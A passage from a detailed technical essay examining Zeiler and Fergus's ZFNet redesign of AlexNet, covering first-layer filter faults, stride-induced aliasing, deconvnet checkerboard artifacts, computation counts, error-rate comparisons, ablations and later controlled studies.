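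Position in the image could explain some of the difference. Layer-5 features are tied to places in the image, and the eyes of dogs facing the camera may be in similar places. Masking the eyes would then change many of the same features even if the network did not match one dog's eyes to another's. The paper does not specify whether the random masks also covered similar places from dog to dog. A mask that changes few features also gets a low score, because unchanged features count as agreeing.

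In layer 7, the scores for eyes, nose and random parts were nearly the same. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the upper layers may be distinguishing between dog breeds, so that masking the same part affects each breed differently. They did not test this, though they could have, for instance, repeated the experiment with five dogs of one breed.

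## Faults found in AlexNet's first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus reported four problems in AlexNet's first two layers. During training, a few first-layer filters became much stronger than the rest. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and some had learned nothing useful. The layer 2 projections contained false patterns, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4. They fixed the first problem with a new training rule and addressed the other three by reducing the size and stride of the first-layer filters.

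### Filters that dominated during training

A filter's strength can be measured by the root mean square (RMS) of its weights,

$$\text{RMS}(w)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of weights, 363 for an 11×11 filter with three colours. When Zeiler and Fergus looked at the first-layer filters during training, they saw that a few dominated. They therefore rescaled any filter in the convolutional layers whose RMS exceeded 0.1. A filter with an RMS of 0.25, for example, would have all its weights multiplied by 0.4, which weakens its responses but leaves its pattern unchanged.

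The paper gives the starting value of all weights as 0.01. If every weight did start at exactly 0.01, the filters in a layer would be identical, and training would never separate them. Zeiler clarifies in his thesis that the weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01. A filter could therefore grow to about ten times its initial strength before the rule took effect.

Zeiler and Fergus don't fully explain why some filters dominated, but they call the rescaling crucial in the first layer, where inputs range from about −128 to 128. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel values it multiplies, so these inputs produce updates about a hundred times larger than inputs between −1 and 1 would. An early lead probably also reinforces itself, because a filter's large activations cause large updates to the layer-2 weights that multiply them, and as those weights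 grow, the updates to the filter grow too.

A strong filter is harmless in itself, because doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles its activations, and halving the layer-2 weights applied to them would cancel the change. But contrast normalization can make a strong filter almost eliminate the activations of neighbouring filters wherever it responds. AlexNet's formula reduces an activation of 100 to about 44 when the neighbouring filters are inactive, but to about 3 when one of them has an activation of 1,000.

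Zeiler and Fergus saw this problem in their own training runs, so it is unclear whether the original AlexNet had it. Krizhevsky and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Zeiler and Fergus do not mention weight decay in their training details, and if they left it out, some filters could have grown unchecked. They give no error rate for a network trained without the rescaling, so the benefit of rescaling is unknown. The evidence may be hard to find in the 2014 version, because the caption describes five pictures, including one in which a single filter dominates, but the figure has only four labelled panels.

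### The gap in the middle frequencies

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that AlexNet's first-layer filters were a mix of "extremely high and low frequency information", with little coverage of the middle frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a frequency of 0.1. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold alternate from one pixel to the next and have a frequency of 0.5.

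For example, suppose a first layer has only two filters, (1, 1, 1, 1) for coarse patterns and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the finest stripes. The image is a row that repeats 1, 1, −1, −1, where 0 is the average brightness. Both filters return zero at every position, so no later layer could detect these stripes. A third filter, (1, 1, −1, −1), would return 4 wherever it lined up with them.

AlexNet's gap was presumably less severe, since it has 96 filters and each responds to a range of frequencies. Zeiler and Fergus did not say which frequencies were missing. Krizhevsky and colleagues had described the filters in 2012 as selective for a variety of frequencies and directions, so the two teams interpreted much the same picture differently. A Fourier transform of each filter would have shown which frequencies the filters covered, but Zeiler and Fergus did not include one.

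The cause of the gap is also unclear. An 11×11 filter is large enough to hold stripes four or five pixels apart, so its size did not prevent it from learning middle frequencies. The stride might have made such filters less useful, because responses four pixels apart record stripes of this width ambiguously, but this should also have affected the finest filters, which AlexNet did learn.

### Dead filters

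Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their smaller filters and stride gave "more distinctive features and fewer 'dead' features". They did not define "dead", but in a picture of first-layer filters it must mean a filter with no usable pattern, such as one that looks like plain grey or noise. They gave no count of dead filters for either network. Each dead filter would waste one of the first layer's 96 feature maps, or about 1%.

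The same word often describes a ReLU unit that never fires, which is a different fault. Suppose a filter has the weights (1, −1) and a bias of −300, and pixel values lie between −128 and 128. The weighted sum can't exceed 256, so the response before rectification is at most −44 and the activation is always zero. The derivative is zero too, so backpropagation can no longer change the weights. Too high a learning rate can cause this, because a single large update may leave a unit unable to fire.

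This silent unit would look like a working edge detector in a picture of the weights, because the picture leaves out the bias. A filter with almost no pattern can still fire if its bias is positive. Its activation is then nearly the same everywhere, and training can continue to change it. A missing pattern is therefore visible in the weights, but finding units that never fire requires recording activations over many images.

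However, the display can mislead if all filters share one brightness scale, because a weak but well-formed filter may look grey beside one twenty times as strong. Zeiler and Fergus do not explain how they scaled the brightness in their pictures.

### How a stride of 4 causes aliasing

Aliasing is the appearance of a false coarse pattern when samples are too far apart to capture a fine one. It is why a finely striped shirt can seem to have broad, wavy bands on television.

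A convolution with a stride of 4 is equivalent to applying the filter at every pixel and then keeping only every fourth response in each direction. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that a convolution without a stride does not cause aliasing, so the problem comes from discarding responses.

Recording a wave reliably takes more than two samples per cycle, a requirement known as the Nyquist limit. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) applies this limit to a stride of 2, which keeps half the samples in each direction and so preserves frequencies up to 1/4 cycle per pixel. By the same rule, a stride of 4 preserves frequencies only up to 1/8 cycle per pixel, or stripes at least eight pixels apart.

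The table compares a wave that repeats every 5 pixels with one that repeats every 20. A stride of 4 keeps only the bold columns, and a stride of 2 keeps all the columns.

| Pixel | **0** | 2 | **4** | 6 | **8** | 10 | **12** | 14 | **16** | 18 | **20** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 5 | **1** | −0.81 | **0.31** | 0.31 | **−0.81** | 1 | **−0.81** | 0.31 | **0.31** | −0.81 | **1** |
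| Period 20 | **1** | 0.81 | **0.31** | −0.31 | **−0.81** | −1 | **−0.81** | −0.31 | **0.31** | 0.81 | **1** |

The two waves are identical in the bold columns. The finer wave completes four fifths of a cycle between one bold column and the next, which looks the same as moving back by one fifth, so it appears to repeat every five samples, or 20 pixels. With a stride of 2, the two rows differ because the finer wave's frequency of 1/5 cycle per pixel is below the limit of 1/4.

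Aliasing can also change the direction of stripes. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels across and every 20 pixels down are steep diagonals. Sampling every 4 pixels makes them look like 45-degree diagonals leaning the other way.

In a photograph, many waves are present at once, and sampling can mix them. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give a formula for this. Let $X(u,v)$ stand for the strength and phase of the wave with $u$ cycles per position across the full map and $v$ down it, and let $X'(u,v)$ stand for the same in the sampled map. With a stride of $r$,

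$$X'(u,v)=\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{a=0}^{r-1}\sum_{b=0}^{r-1}X\!\left(\frac{u+a}{r},\frac{v+b}{r}\right).$$

Sampling thus mixes frequencies that are $1/r$ of a cycle per position apart. Each frequency component of the sampled map is the average of 16 components of the full map when the stride is 4, and of four when the stride is 2.

This mixing does not always destroy information. If only one of the 16 frequencies is strong, a later layer could still identify it, but several strong ones are much harder to separate. Ribeiro and Schön distinguish these cases when they measure aliasing. A first-layer filter for fine stripes mostly responds to a narrow range of frequencies, so a coarse pattern in its feature map might reliably indicate fine stripes in the photograph. A wave that exceeds the Nyquist limit may therefore still be recoverable, although recovery is guaranteed only within the limit.

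Engineers usually prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before sampling it. Averaging five neighbouring pixels removes a wave that repeats every five pixels, so it can't turn into a false pattern. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) suggests that a convnet's filters could learn to do this blurring if they are large enough. AlexNet's coarse filters ignore fine patterns, so they are fairly safe with a stride of 4. Its finest filters respond to patterns that this stride can't record properly, so a first layer with many such filters was likely to produce aliasing.

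### What rectification and pooling change

Rectification and max pooling can also cause aliasing, according to *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*. Rectification flattens the lower half of a wave, and the sharp corners this creates add frequencies higher than the wave's own. These can exceed the sampling limit even if the original frequency does not.

A wave with a period of 12 pixels, for example, is coarse enough for AlexNet's four-pixel stride. Its samples might be 1, −0.5, −0.5, repeating. If the photograph moves by two pixels, they become 0.5, −1, 0.5. Rectification turns these two rows into 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, 0, 0.5. Max pooling over three positions then returns 1 for the first row and 0.5 for the second, so the two-pixel shift halves the response.

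Pooling also increases the distance between samples. AlexNet's pooling has a stride of 2, so layer 2 receives one value for every eight pixels in each direction. With a first-layer stride of 2 and the same pooling, it receives one for every four.

With a first-layer stride of 2, the convolution reduces the period-5 wave to the repeating values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81. Rectifying these values and pooling over three positions with a stride of 2 gives 1, 0.31, 1, 0.31, 1, which repeats every five pooled values, or 20 pixels. AlexNet's first-layer stride of 4 produces the same five pooled values, repeating every 40 pixels. So in this simplified case, the redesigned convolution preserves the fine wave, but the pooling after it does not.

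A real first layer has many feature maps, which together may preserve information that a single map loses. Still, the smaller stride is unlikely to have removed all aliasing. Zeiler and Fergus report no aliasing artifacts in their own layer-2 pictures, which can only mean that none are visible.

### Which faults needed the deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus could have found the first-layer faults without a deconvnet. A layer-1 projection is the filter multiplied by its activation, so it shows the same pattern as a picture of the weights. Anyone could have looked for dead filters or missing frequencies in the pictures that Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012, and a program could have found dominant filters from their RMS values alone.

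The deconvnet made the aliasing artifacts in layer 2 visible. Pictures of the weights are little help in that layer, and crops of the photographs that activated a filter most would not have revealed the artifacts, since the crops look normal however badly the network samples them. Other methods might have worked, especially the gradient, which also passes signals back through the strided filters. One could have predicted some aliasing at a stride of 4 from the Nyquist limit alone, but not whether it was bad enough to matter.

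The artifacts may also have been easy to overlook without a cleaner network for comparison. Zeiler's thesis follows an earlier version of the paper, in which the network still has 11×11 filters and a stride of 4. The thesis shows layer-2 projections from that network and describes them as corners and combinations of edges and colours, without mentioning aliasing.

### A fault in the network or in the picture

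The deconvnet could have created some of the artifacts itself, because its transposed filters produce regular patterns when the stride is above 1. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) studied this problem in networks that generate images, in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. If the filter's width is not divisible by the stride, more copies of the filter overlap on some pixels than on others, which can produce a checkerboard pattern.

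This condition applies to both first layers. The counts below assume that the program places a copy at every possible position.

| First layer | Copies over a pixel, in one dimension | In two dimensions | Pattern repeats every |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 11×11 with stride 4 | 2 or 3 | 4, 6 or 9 | 4 pixels |
| ZFNet, 7×7 with stride 2 | 3 or 4 | 9, 12 or 16 | 2 pixels |

In AlexNet, the most heavily covered pixels receive 2.25 times as many copies as the least covered. A 12×12 filter with a stride of 4 would have covered all pixels equally. In ZFNet the ratio is about 1.8, and the pattern is finer, so it is probably harder to see. The redesigned network's cleaner pictures could therefore be partly due to a less visible checkerboard rather than to less aliasing.

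The counts overstate how regular a real projection is. Unpooling fills only one position in each pooling region, so the program places far fewer copies, and the photograph affects where they go. But all the copies in an AlexNet projection still fall on a grid with a spacing of four pixels, so parts of a smooth edge may not line up.

Odena and colleagues found similar patterns in gradients. In one experiment, they trained an image generator against a second network that scored its output. When the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels. With a stride of 1, the artifacts were very mild. In images made by following gradients, they also saw fine noise that was less regular, and thought that max pooling caused it. They did not test deconvnets, but a deconvnet sends its signal back through the same kinds of operation.

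A checkerboard in a projection can reflect a real flaw in the network as well as a defect of the picture, because the same overlap exists in the forward pass. In AlexNet, some pixels contribute to nine positions of each first-layer filter and others to only four. Odena and colleagues point out that uneven gradients mean a network gives some pixels much more influence than others for no good reason.

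Uneven coverage affects every photograph, even one of a blank wall, whereas aliasing occurs only when an image contains a pattern too fine for the stride to capture accurately. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the artifacts to the stride of 4, which can cause both problems, and reported no measurement of aliasing that would distinguish them.

One test that could have helped is projecting activations from an untrained AlexNet. Odena and colleagues saw checkerboards in image generators with random weights, which showed that the architecture alone could produce them. Another test is to move the photograph by one, two and three pixels, realign the resulting projections and average them. Odena and colleagues report that varying the image position this way cancels some of the checkerboard in gradient-based pictures.

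The most direct test would be to compute AlexNet's first-layer responses at every pixel, without using projections, and measure how much of their strength lies above 1/8 cycle per pixel. Ribeiro and Schön made a similar measurement on a later convnet, ResNet34, and found aliasing in roughly half of the frequency components after its downsampling steps. For AlexNet, the best evidence that the network itself was at fault is that ZFNet made fewer errors. But ZFNet's first layer also computes four times as many responses, which could have helped for other reasons.

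## The ZFNet architecture and its measured gain

ZFNet has the same eight layers as AlexNet, with the same numbers of filters and units. Zeiler and Fergus changed the size of the first-layer filters, the strides of the first two convolutions and the connections between layers. On the ImageNet validation images, a single ZFNet had a top-5 error of 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for an AlexNet they trained themselves. They made all the changes together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the gain.

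### The two networks layer by layer

The third number in each filter size is the number of colours or feature maps that the filter reads.

| Layer | AlexNet | Grid | ZFNet | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11×11×3, stride 4 | 55×55 | 96 filters, **7×7**×3, **stride 2** | 110×110 |
| Pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | 27×27 | 3×3, stride 2 | 55×55 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5×5×48, stride 1 | 27×27 | 256 filters, 5×5×**96**, **stride 2** | 26×26 |
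| Pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | 13×13 | 3×3, stride 2 | 13×13 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3×3×256 | 13×13 | 384 filters, 3×3×256 | 13×13 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3×3×192 | 13×13 | 384 filters, 3×3×**384** | 13×13 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3×3×192 | 13×13 | 256 filters, 3×3×**384** | 13×13 |
| Pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | 6×6 | 3×3, stride 2 | 6×6 |
| 6 and 7 | 4,096 units each | none | 4,096 units each | none |
| 8 | 1,000 units | none | 1,000 units | none |

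The smaller filters and stride in layer 1 were meant to fix the missing frequencies and the aliasing. Zeiler and Fergus give no reason for the new stride in layer 2, but it keeps layer 3 and above the same size as in AlexNet. Multiplying the strides gives the distance between neighbouring responses, measured in pixels of the input image. The first convolution, first pooling, second convolution and second pooling have strides of 4, 2, 1 and 2 in AlexNet and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in ZFNet, so the distance after the second pooling is 16 pixels in both. The smaller stride in the first convolution enlarges layer 2's input from a 27×27 grid to a 55×55 one.

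If layer 2 had kept its stride of 1, the grids above it would have been about twice as wide and high. The network would have needed about 4.5 billion multiplications per image, nearly four times as many as ZFNet, and layer 6 would have had 177 million weights instead of 38 million.

As with AlexNet, the published sizes are slightly inconsistent. A 7×7 filter moving in steps of 2 has 109 positions across a 224-pixel image, not 110, so the program must have added a border of zeros that the paper does not mention. The caption to ZFNet's diagram puts pooling before normalization, the reverse of AlexNet's order, and Zeiler and Fergus do not comment on this small difference.

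### Which connections became dense

Zeiler and Fergus trained ZFNet on one graphics card and replaced AlexNet's sparse connections with dense ones, so every filter takes input from all the feature maps in the layer below. They list AlexNet's sparse layers as 3, 4 and 5, but Krizhevsky and colleagues list them as 2, 4 and 5.

Most likely, the later paper contains an error and ZFNet is dense throughout. The table above is based on this assumption. If Zeiler and Fergus did leave layer 2 sparse, each of its filters would take 48 maps as input instead of 96, and the layer would need half as much computation.

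### Computation

The usual measure of a convnet's cost is the number of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies one weight by one input and adds the product to a running sum. A convolutional layer needs

$$\text{positions}\times\text{filters}\times\text{weights per filter}.$$

For AlexNet's first layer, this is 55×55 × 96 × 363, or about 105 million. ZFNet's first layer has four times as many positions but only 147 weights per filter, so the total rises to 171 million. The middle column below is for a hypothetical AlexNet with dense connections and its original filter sizes and strides. Figures are in millions per image, and rounding slightly affects the sums.

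| Layer | AlexNet | AlexNet, dense | ZFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 171 |
| 2 | 224 | 448 | 415 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 112 | 224 | 224 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 to 8 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Total** | **724** | **1,135** | **1,168** |

ZFNet therefore needs about 61% more computation than AlexNet, and more than nine tenths of the increase comes from the dense connections. The changes to filter size and stride add only 33 million multiply-adds, because a slightly smaller grid in layer 2 partly offsets the extra work in layer 1. The number of weights rises only from 61.0 million to 62.4 million, because nearly all of them are in the fully connected layers.

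In their slides for the 2012 competition, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 630 million connections, about 13% below the count here, but did not explain how they arrived at that figure. The convolutional layers' share of computation agrees better. It is 92% for AlexNet and 95% for ZFNet in the table, and Krizhevsky (2014) gave a range of 90 to 95% for convnets in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*.

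### Training

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on the 1.3 million training images of the 2012 competition. They scaled each photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, kept the central square and subtracted the average training image. They then took ten 224×224 pixel crops from each square: the four corners and the centre, each with its mirror image. They processed 128 images at a time. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, started at 0.01, and they lowered it by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling. They used a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each adjustment over to the next.

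Layers 6 and 7 of ZFNet use dropout, which sets each unit's output to zero with probability 0.5 during training. This reduces overfitting because no unit can depend on particular other units being active.

They stopped training after 70 epochs, which took around 12 days on a single GTX 580. AlexNet took five to six days on two of these cards for about 90 epochs, equivalent to 10 to 12 days on one card. By the counts above, ZFNet's 70 epochs needed about 25% more multiply-adds than AlexNet's 90, so the times are roughly consistent. It is less clear how ZFNet fit into one card's 3 GB of memory, since AlexNet used about 2 GB on each of two cards.

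ZFNet's training recipe differs from AlexNet's in ways that could affect the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues cut their training crops at random positions, which gave 2,048 versions of each image, while Zeiler and Fergus used ten. Krizhevsky and colleagues also varied the colours of the training images, which lowered top-1 error by more than one percentage point. Zeiler and Fergus do not mention colour changes. They also do not say whether they trained their copy of AlexNet with its original recipe or with their own, which includes a rule that rescales dominant filters.

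The new architecture may not have been the only improvement. In the abstract of a July 2013 talk, *Training Large Convolutional Neural Network Models for Image Classification*, Fergus (2013) presented the visualization technique together with "several novel approaches to regularizing the capacity of the network", and credited these methods with making it possible to beat AlexNet. Regularization techniques limit overfitting. The paper that followed in November describes dropout, which was not new, and filter rescaling, but no other new method of this kind.

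### Error rates

The table gives the published results in per cent. Only the seven AlexNets used training data beyond the 2012 images.

| Model | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation | Top-5, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7 | 18.2 | not given |
| AlexNet, trained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 | not given |
| **ZFNet** | **38.4** | **16.5** | not given |
| ZFNet with wider middle layers | 37.5 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
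| Five AlexNets | 38.1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Seven AlexNets, extra data | 36.7 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Five ZFNets | 36.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Five ZFNets and the wider one | 36.0 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the two single networks that Zeiler and Fergus trained themselves, which had validation errors of 18.1% and 16.5%. The difference of 1.6 points amounts to 800 of the 50,000 validation images. In the text they report a gain of 1.7 points on the test set, but their table has no test figures for these single networks. The 1.7 must be the difference between 16.5% and AlexNet's published validation error of 18.2%.

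The gain is too large to be explained by the choice of validation images. Two equally good networks that made their mistakes independently would typically differ by about 0.24 points in measured error, and by less if they tended to fail on the same images. Random starting weights also affect the error, and Zeiler and Fergus do not report how much a single ZFNet's error varied between training runs. Their copy of AlexNet came within 0.1 points of the original's error, which suggests that this variation was small.

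Averaging several networks reduces ZFNet's advantage. Five ZFNets had 1.1 points less error than five AlexNets. Zeiler and Fergus report an improvement of 1.6 points on the test set, from 16.4% to 14.8%, but that compares five AlexNets with six networks, one of which was wider. Their five ZFNets, trained without the extra data, matched the seven AlexNets that had won in 2012.

The wider network has 512, 1,024 and 512 maps in layers 3, 4 and 5 instead of 384, 384 and 256. It needs about 2.5 billion multiply-adds per image, more than twice as many as ZFNet, and its error is only half a point lower.

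### Removing and widening layers

Zeiler and Fergus also tested which parts of the networks mattered by removing layers or changing their size and training each altered network from scratch. They removed layers only from their copy of AlexNet. Training error in this table is top-1, so it should be compared with top-1 validation error.

| Network | Top-1, training | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation |
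|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, all layers | 35.1 | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Without layer 7 | 27.4 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 50.1 |

Removing layers 3 and 4 raised top-5 error by 4.0 points, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it by 4.3. Removing all four layers gave an error of 50.1%, compared with about 26% if the two effects had added up. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more than any particular part of the network.

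Zeiler and Fergus describe the increase in error from removing layers 6 and 7 as slight, and find this surprising because these layers hold most of the network's weights, about four fifths. The increase is small for the number of weights removed, but it is still more than twice the reduction in error from AlexNet to ZFNet.

The number of weights cannot explain the four-layer network's high error. That network has about 10 million weights and an error of 50.1%, while the network without layers 6 and 7 has about 11.5 million weights and an error of 22.4%. Overfitting isn't the cause either, because the four-layer network did almost as badly on its training images.

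Depth is a reasonable explanation, but removing layers also changed other things. Without layers 3 and 4, each layer-5 activation depends on a 99×99-pixel patch of the image instead of a 163×163 one. In the full-depth version, layers 6 and 7 can combine evidence from different parts of the image, but the four-layer network has only a softmax classifier above these smaller patches. Removing layers 6 and 7 also removes dropout, which AlexNet uses only there. This would explain why removing them lowered training error from 35.1% to 27.4% but raised validation error, a typical sign of overfitting. Some of the 4.3 points may therefore be due to the loss of dropout rather than depth.

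Another possible explanation is that the four-layer network trained badly. The best system based on hand-designed features in 2012 had a top-5 error of 26.2%, about half that of the four-layer network. Zeiler and Fergus report one result per network and do not mention trying other learning rates, so poor settings could have exaggerated the drop in accuracy.

Changing the width of ZFNet's layers had smaller effects.

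| Change to ZFNet | Top-1, training | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| 2,048 units in layers 6 and 7 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 17.6 |
| 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 | 22.0 | 38.8 | 17.0 |
| Wider layers 3, 4 and 5 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
| Wider layers 3 to 5 and 8,192 units | 10.0 | 38.3 | 16.9 |

Doubling the size of the fully connected layers made ZFNet much more accurate on its training images but slightly less accurate on new ones. Widening the middle layers improved accuracy on both, though mostly on the training images. With both changes, the network's first guess was wrong for only 10% of training images, but most of the gain on new images from widening the middle layers was lost.

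### What the gain can be credited to

ZFNet differs from the copy of AlexNet in its filter size, both strides, connections and amount of computation, and it seems to differ in the order of pooling and normalization too. Separating the effects of these changes would require training networks with one change at a time, such as an AlexNet with 7×7 filters or one with dense connections. The paper's table of architectural variants covers twelve networks, but the ten besides these two all alter layers 3 to 7. At around 12 days per run, training a few more networks would have been slow but possible.

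Dense connections probably did not produce the gain by themselves. In *Deep Roots*, Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2017) compared AlexNet with and without its sparse connections and found that the sparse version had about one point *less* top-5 error. They report that the sparse version has 57% fewer weights, but this seems to be a mistake, because in the counts above the dense version needs 57% more multiply-adds and has only 2% more weights. If dense connections raised ZFNet's error by as much, the other changes must have lowered it by more than 1.6 points.

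A network that Krizhevsky trained in 2014 suggests a smaller effect. It had dense connections, but he adjusted the number of filters to keep the total numbers of weights and connections within a few per cent of AlexNet's. Its top-1 error was 42.3% on the central crop of each image. Published AlexNet results average the predictions for ten crops, which lowered top-1 error by 1.5 points when Krizhevsky and colleagues tested this on the 2010 competition's images. Subtracting those 1.5 points leaves about 40.8%, practically the same as AlexNet's 40.7%. The comparison is rough because the 2014 network also had a different kind of output layer.

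These results also suggest that extra computation is not the main cause of the gain, because nearly all of ZFNet's extra computation comes from the dense connections. The wider ZFNet is further evidence, since it doubled the computation and gained only half a point. But adding maps in the middle of a network may have a different effect from using a finer grid near the bottom, even if both add the same amount of computation.

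The training errors fit the idea that ZFNet's lower layers pass on more useful information. From AlexNet to ZFNet, top-1 error fell by 2.0 points on the training images and by 2.1 on the validation images. If ZFNet had only reduced overfitting, the drop would have been mainly in validation error. More capacity to memorize would have mainly lowered training error, as it did when the middle layers were widened and training error fell by 14.3 points but validation error by only 0.9. However, this comparison covers only one pair of networks and can't separate the effect of smaller filters from that of smaller strides.

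*Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) reports a rebuilt ZFNet with a top-5 error of 14.8%, which is 1.7 percentage points lower than the original's. The researchers attribute the improvement to taking the corner crops from the whole photograph instead of from its central square, though they also varied the colours in training, which may have contributed. So a change in cropping, which isn't part of the architecture, may have helped about as much as the whole redesign. The comparison between ZFNet and AlexNet is still valid if Zeiler and Fergus trained both in the same way, but it depends heavily on that condition.

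The same 2014 paper reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that AlexNet's first layer was at fault. The researchers trained a modified AlexNet that kept the 11×11 filters and the stride of 4 but moved the first two pooling steps one layer later, so that pooling followed layers 2 and 3 instead of layers 1 and 2. This network would still have had any aliasing from the first convolution, yet its top-5 error was 13.9%, almost a percentage point lower than ZFNet's.

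The modified AlexNet had other advantages. It trained for 90 epochs instead of 70, and it needs at least 1.9 billion multiply-adds per image because layers 2 and 3 work on finer grids. The researchers did not train an unmodified AlexNet with the same crops, so the benefit of moving the pooling is unknown. But in both the modified AlexNet and ZFNet, layer 2 receives a 55×55 grid instead of the original's 27×27. This finer grid could account for much of ZFNet's gain. If so, Zeiler and Fergus were broadly right to credit a design that "retains much more information" in the first two layers, but the large filters and stride they blamed were not the only way to lose that information, and may not have been the main one.

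### Transfer to other image collections

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether ZFNet's features were useful for other collections of photographs, including Caltech-101 and the larger Caltech-256. They kept layers 1 to 7 as trained on ImageNet and trained only a new softmax classifier on the new images. For comparison, they trained the whole network on the new images from random weights. ImageNet contained 44 photographs from Caltech-101 and 243 from Caltech-256, so they removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

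| Collection | ZFNet trained on ImageNet | ZFNet from random weights | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 30 images per class | 86.5% | 46.5% | 84.3% |
| Caltech-256, 60 images per class | 74.2% | 38.8% | 55.2% |
| PASCAL 2012 | 79.0% | not given | 82.2% |

On Caltech-256, six training images per class were enough to beat the best earlier result, which had used 60. PASCAL was harder. Its photographs are full scenes that can contain several kinds of object, while the softmax classifier predicts a single class for each image. ZFNet averaged 3.2 points below the best competition entry, though it did better on five of the 20 classes. A convnet by Maxime Oquab and colleagues, with a classifier better suited to the task, reached 82.8%.

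The results are strong evidence for training on ImageNet first, but not for the redesign. Donahue and colleagues had scored 86.1% on Caltech-101 with features from a network modelled on AlexNet, 0.4 points below Zeiler and Fergus's 86.5%, which has a stated uncertainty of 0.5 points. In a separate table, what appears to be the same ZFNet set-up scores 85.4%, so the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence that the redesign helped.

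That table shows how accuracy varies with the layer that supplies the classifier's features. On Caltech-256, a linear classifier scored 24.6% with layer 1, 51.3% with layer 4, 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. On Caltech-101, layers 5 and 7 both gave about 86%. The network is the same in every case, so poor training of a cut-down network can't explain the lower scores from earlier layers. But on ImageNet, the lower layers were trained to supply the layers above them rather than a classifier, so a shallow network trained for the task might score higher than the lower layers did here.

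## Later evidence on first-layer filters, stride and aliasing

ZFNet still outperformed AlexNet when other researchers trained both in the same way. Zeiler and Fergus's explanation for the improvement is less well supported, because several later networks perform well with a first-layer stride of 4 or more. Researchers also found aliasing in many convnets, including some whose first layer has the same filter size and stride as ZFNet's.

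### AlexNet and ZFNet under the same training

He and Sun (2014) came closest to a controlled comparison in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*. They rebuilt AlexNet and ZFNet and trained both with the same crops, colour changes and learning rates. AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.0% and ZFNet 14.8%, a gap of 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 in 2013.

He and Sun ignored AlexNet's split between two graphics cards, so their copy presumably had dense connections. Their figures are consistent with this, since their AlexNet needs only slightly less computation than ZFNet. The two networks differ mainly in the size of the first-layer filters and the strides of the first two convolutions, which is good evidence that ZFNet's gain came from those changes and not from the connections.

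Two other teams found larger gaps, but the networks they compared differed in more ways. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) compared a fast network, CNN-F, modelled on AlexNet, with a medium one, CNN-M, modelled on ZFNet. *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), a New York University project that included Fergus, compared a "fast" model with an "accurate" one. The table gives top-5 errors on the validation images.

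| Comparison | 11×11 filters, stride 4 | 7×7 filters, stride 2 | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Sun | 16.0% | 14.8% | Stride of layer 2 |
| Sermanet and colleagues | 16.4% | 14.2% | An extra convolutional layer, larger filters in layer 2, different pooling, nearly twice as many connections |
| Chatfield and colleagues | 16.7% | 13.7% | Stride of layer 2, half as many filters again in layer 1, twice as many in layers 3 to 5 |

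CNN-M needs more than twice the computation of CNN-F, according to He and Sun. Widening ZFNet's middle layers had gained only half a point in 2013, so CNN-M's extra filters probably don't explain the whole 3.0-point difference. But CNN-F was narrower than ZFNet, and a narrow network may benefit more from extra filters. Sermanet and colleagues write that a larger stride "will hurt accuracy", but they did not change the stride alone.

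Chatfield and colleagues also trained a slow network, CNN-S, which has the same first-layer filters as CNN-M but a stride of 1 instead of 2 in layer 2, with coarser pooling to compensate. Its error was 13.1%, 0.6 points lower than CNN-M's, but it took about 1.8 times the computation. It did no better than CNN-M on the PASCAL 2007 photographs. Zeiler and Fergus's stride of 2 in layer 2 therefore seems to have been a reasonable compromise.

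He and Sun found larger gains in the layers above the first. They started from an eight-layer model whose first layer had 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, and kept that layer unchanged. In later layers, they replaced large filters with stacks of smaller ones that needed about the same total computation. Top-5 error fell from 15.9% to 13.3%, a drop more than twice as large as the one from AlexNet to ZFNet.

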